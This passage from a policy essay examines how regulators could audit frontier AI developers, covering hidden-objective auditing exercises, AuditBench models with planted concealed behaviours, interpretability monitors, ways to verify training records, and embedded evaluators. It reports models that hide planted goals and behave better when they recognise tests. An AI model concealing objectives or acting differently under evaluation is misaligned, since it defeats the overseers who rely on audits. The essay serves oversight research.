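|h − Σ aᵢdᵢ|² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

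The first term penalises a poor approximation, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises the use of many patterns at once. Only a few patterns are therefore active for any given word, and a researcher can often guess what one represents by reading the texts in which it is strongest. If a pattern is strong both in documents about the errors of reward models and when the chatbot adds chocolate to a soup, that is a good clue to why the chatbot adds it, and it gives the team something to search for in the training data.

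The exercise favoured the auditors in one respect, because the training data included documents that more or less stated the objective. Real developers don't usually write down the flaws they cause by accident, and with subliminal learning the data would look like random numbers. The exercise also can't show whether access to the weights or to the data mattered more, since the losing team had neither.

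Researchers have since replaced the human teams with AI agents. In a 2025 follow-up by Anthropic, an agent identified the same hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many independent attempts, the figure rose to 42%. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues then built *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 language models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. The models don't disclose these behaviours when asked. The investigating agent did best with tools that only sent the models varied messages, although tools that used the models' internals sometimes helped. Planted behaviour was easier to detect in models that had learned it from documents than in those that had learned it from example conversations, which supports the suspicion that the 2025 exercise was relatively easy.

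A model's internals contain information that its answers don't, but investigators can't always make good use of it. This complicates the case for white-box access.

### What interpretability can support so far

Anthropic has invested more than most developers in interpretability, the study of a model's internals. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's team would stop focusing on complete explanations of neural networks, which had proved difficult, and concentrate on safety work that can produce results within 18 months.

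Lindsey sees promise in translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues published a version of this in 2025, in which a second language model is trained to take the first model's activity as input and answer questions about it. An inspector could ask what goal the first model is pursuing, or whether it represents its situation as a test. The second model could sometimes recover information that the first had acquired through fine-tuning and that didn't appear in the first model's input text. But because the answers come from a language model, they can sound convincing even when they are wrong.

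Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its products are already based on such tools. Lindsey writes that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. This caution is credible because it runs against a developer's commercial interest in presenting its safety research well.

Developers could not comply with a law that required them to explain exactly how a frontier model reaches its answers, because nobody can do this. A law could reasonably require them to let an inspector record the model's internal activity during her own tests, and to give her the tools they use themselves. She could treat her findings as leads to check against the model's behaviour and the training records, as the successful teams in Anthropic's exercise did.

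### How to check that a training record is true

The teams in Anthropic's exercise could assume that the training data was genuine, but an inspector can't, because a developer with something to hide could give her a cleaned-up copy. Researchers have proposed three ways to check the data, at very different costs.

The cheapest way to verify training records is a commitment. During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the other numbers needed to continue the run. For every checkpoint and every batch of data, the developer calculates a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the file. The developer sends the hashes to the regulator immediately and keeps the files. If an inspector asks for a file two years later, she calculates its hash and compares it with the one the developer sent. The hash of the last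 checkpoint should also match that of the model customers are using. This costs almost nothing beyond the storage, but it proves only that the files haven't changed since the developer submitted the hashes, not that they were accurate to begin with.

To find out, the inspector can re-run part of the training. She loads a checkpoint, trains on the recorded data up to the next one, and checks whether she gets the same weights. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed a scheme of this kind in 2021 under the name "proof of learning". Suppose there are 10,000 intervals between checkpoints and the developer falsified 1% of them. If she re-runs 300 intervals at random, the chance that she picks at least one false interval is

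1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This takes 3% of the computing power of the original run, which is still a lot for a frontier model. If the developer falsified just one interval, to hide one small dataset, her chance of catching it is only 3%. She can improve it by choosing intervals in which the weights changed unusually. The checkpoints also need considerable storage. At 14 bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a model with 100 billion weights takes up 1.4 terabytes, and 10,000 take up 14 petabytes. Saving checkpoints less often would reduce the storage needed, but each re-run would take longer.

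Re-running the training is also inexact, because different chips round numbers slightly differently and the differences grow over many steps. If the inspector tolerates small discrepancies, a dishonest developer can try to hide changes within them, and other researchers soon showed how to forge records that pass. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh solved the rounding problem in 2024 by having the developer train at a higher precision and record how it rounded. This let them reproduce a run exactly on different types of chip, but the largest model they tried was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights.

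In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud found a way for an inspector to check a developer's claims about training data by running the model, without having to train it. A language model is slightly better at predicting text it has just trained on than similar text it hasn't seen, so the inspector can test whether each checkpoint shows this advantage on the data that the developer claims to have used just before it.

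The third option is a cryptographic proof of training. The developer produces a mathematical proof that it carried out every training step correctly on the data it committed to, and the inspector can check the proof without seeing the data or the weights. That would remove the conflict between inspection and trade secrets, but producing the proof is slow. Kaizen, a system that Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues published in 2024, took about 15 minutes per training step for an image network with 10 million weights and 16 images per step. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years to prove. The proof was 1.63 megabytes and took 130 milliseconds to check, however long the training lasted.

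Proofs about the use of a model are more advanced. In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang proved in less than 15 minutes that a language model with 13 billion weights had produced a particular output. Such a proof could stop a developer from answering an auditor's query with another model's response. This kind of cheating was hard to detect in Goyal's second task without access to the internals.

None of these methods shows that the record is complete, since a developer could train on further data elsewhere without disclosing it. An employee might report this through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. There are also theoretical limits to what any inspection can establish if a developer is determined to deceive.

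Regulators could reasonably require commitments now, because they take little computation and nobody can create them convincingly after an incident. Re-running selected intervals of training would be practical in a serious investigation, probably on the developer's own computers. Proving a whole frontier training run would require an enormous improvement on the 2024 results.

### Security, secrets and staff

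Developers object to deep access mainly because it makes theft easier. Anyone who steals a frontier model's weights gets the model without its safeguards, and each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. Developers also worry about revealing training methods that competitors would like to copy.

These concerns are reasonable, but they don't apply only to white-box access. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used ordinary queries to extract training data from models and to train cheaper imitations. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their systems. They suggest that a few members of an audit team could see the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Where even that is too risky, an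 AI system could analyse the material and give the auditors only a summary. Similarly, the reporters who audited Amsterdam's welfare model had officials run their tests.

The EU has adopted some protections of this kind. Before appointing an outside expert, the European Commission must assess her security arrangements and review her contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object if it thinks she isn't independent or qualified. Developers have a stronger complaint about the Commission's power to have logs switched off, because the same logs would help them detect theft. But if a developer could see every test, it could train its next model to pass them. The Commission may have logs switched off only as far as an evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require, so it will probably have to negotiate with developers over particular logs.

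The shortage of qualified people may be harder to solve. Before its powers took effect, the AI Office had 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even if all of them work on safety, the office will have fewer than 80 safety staff for the more than 30 companies that received the first requests, some of which employ thousands. Its staff also can't expect to find models of a familiar type, as US bank examiners could.

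Frontier models also change faster than anyone can audit them. A developer may adjust a chatbot's weights, instructions and filters at any time, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to freeze a model's weights before certification. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. A finding about a model's refusal to help hackers, for example, might lapse on the day the developer retrains the model. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as management at regular intervals, do a new review after a major release or serious incident, and use automatic tests in between.

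Models may also recognise tests and behave better during them. To learn how a model behaves outside tests, an auditor needs records of ordinary use, including use by the developer's own staff. An auditor who visits only once has little chance to collect these records.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Embedded evaluation is meant to deal with several of these problems. Independent evaluators would get employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. They could follow a model from the first training runs, see which problems the staff discussed, and keep up with changes. The European Commission's November 2026 *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on the idea in January 2027.

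The call consists mostly of open questions. The AI Office asks whether evaluators should see training data, internal logs and models that only employees use, and whether developers should tell them in advance about new training methods. It also asks who would settle disputes over the scope of an evaluation, and how long a developer could delay or redact a report. The investigation at OpenAI's offices shows why the last two questions matter.

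Working closely with a company can also make evaluators less independent. After a year among its engineers, they may start to share the engineers' assumptions or hope for a job there. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors who see less but are more independent. As safeguards, the AI Office mentions rotating evaluators and making them wait before they move to a company they have evaluated. Brundage and colleagues want similar waiting periods, and want auditors to disclose their financial ties and find sources of income other than the companies they audit. A regulator could also use both kinds of auditor and let the outside auditors test the embedded evaluators' claims.

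In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, and let the government require limits on how quickly capabilities grow. Under the liability rule, Hugging Face could presumably have claimed compensation from OpenAI without proving which design decision led to the break-in. The draft therefore combines inspection of the design with liability for the outcome. It has one Republican backer and isn't law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, by which time developers will probably have replaced their current models several times.

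Government evaluators wouldn't depend on the company for their income, as private auditors might. But the government would have to recruit them from the same small group of experts that developers are trying to hire. Developers may also object to showing their weights and methods to a government that is both a customer and a regulator.

Evaluators will increasingly have to inspect work done by AI systems, which now write code for training new models, generate data for them and grade their answers. If an AI system chose the filter for a dataset, the engineers may not know why. The EU's public summary covers synthetic data but not code written by AI systems. In October the European Commission convened its scientific panel to discuss loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. In November the AI Office briefed another advisory body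 on the automation of AI research, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Requiring developers to disclose how they used AI to build a model would give evaluators a starting point. They would learn much more from a record of which decisions people reviewed, which model made the others, and what instructions it was given than from the percentage of code written by AI. If the model used in development turned out to have a hidden flaw of its own, evaluators could find the datasets and programs it had worked on.
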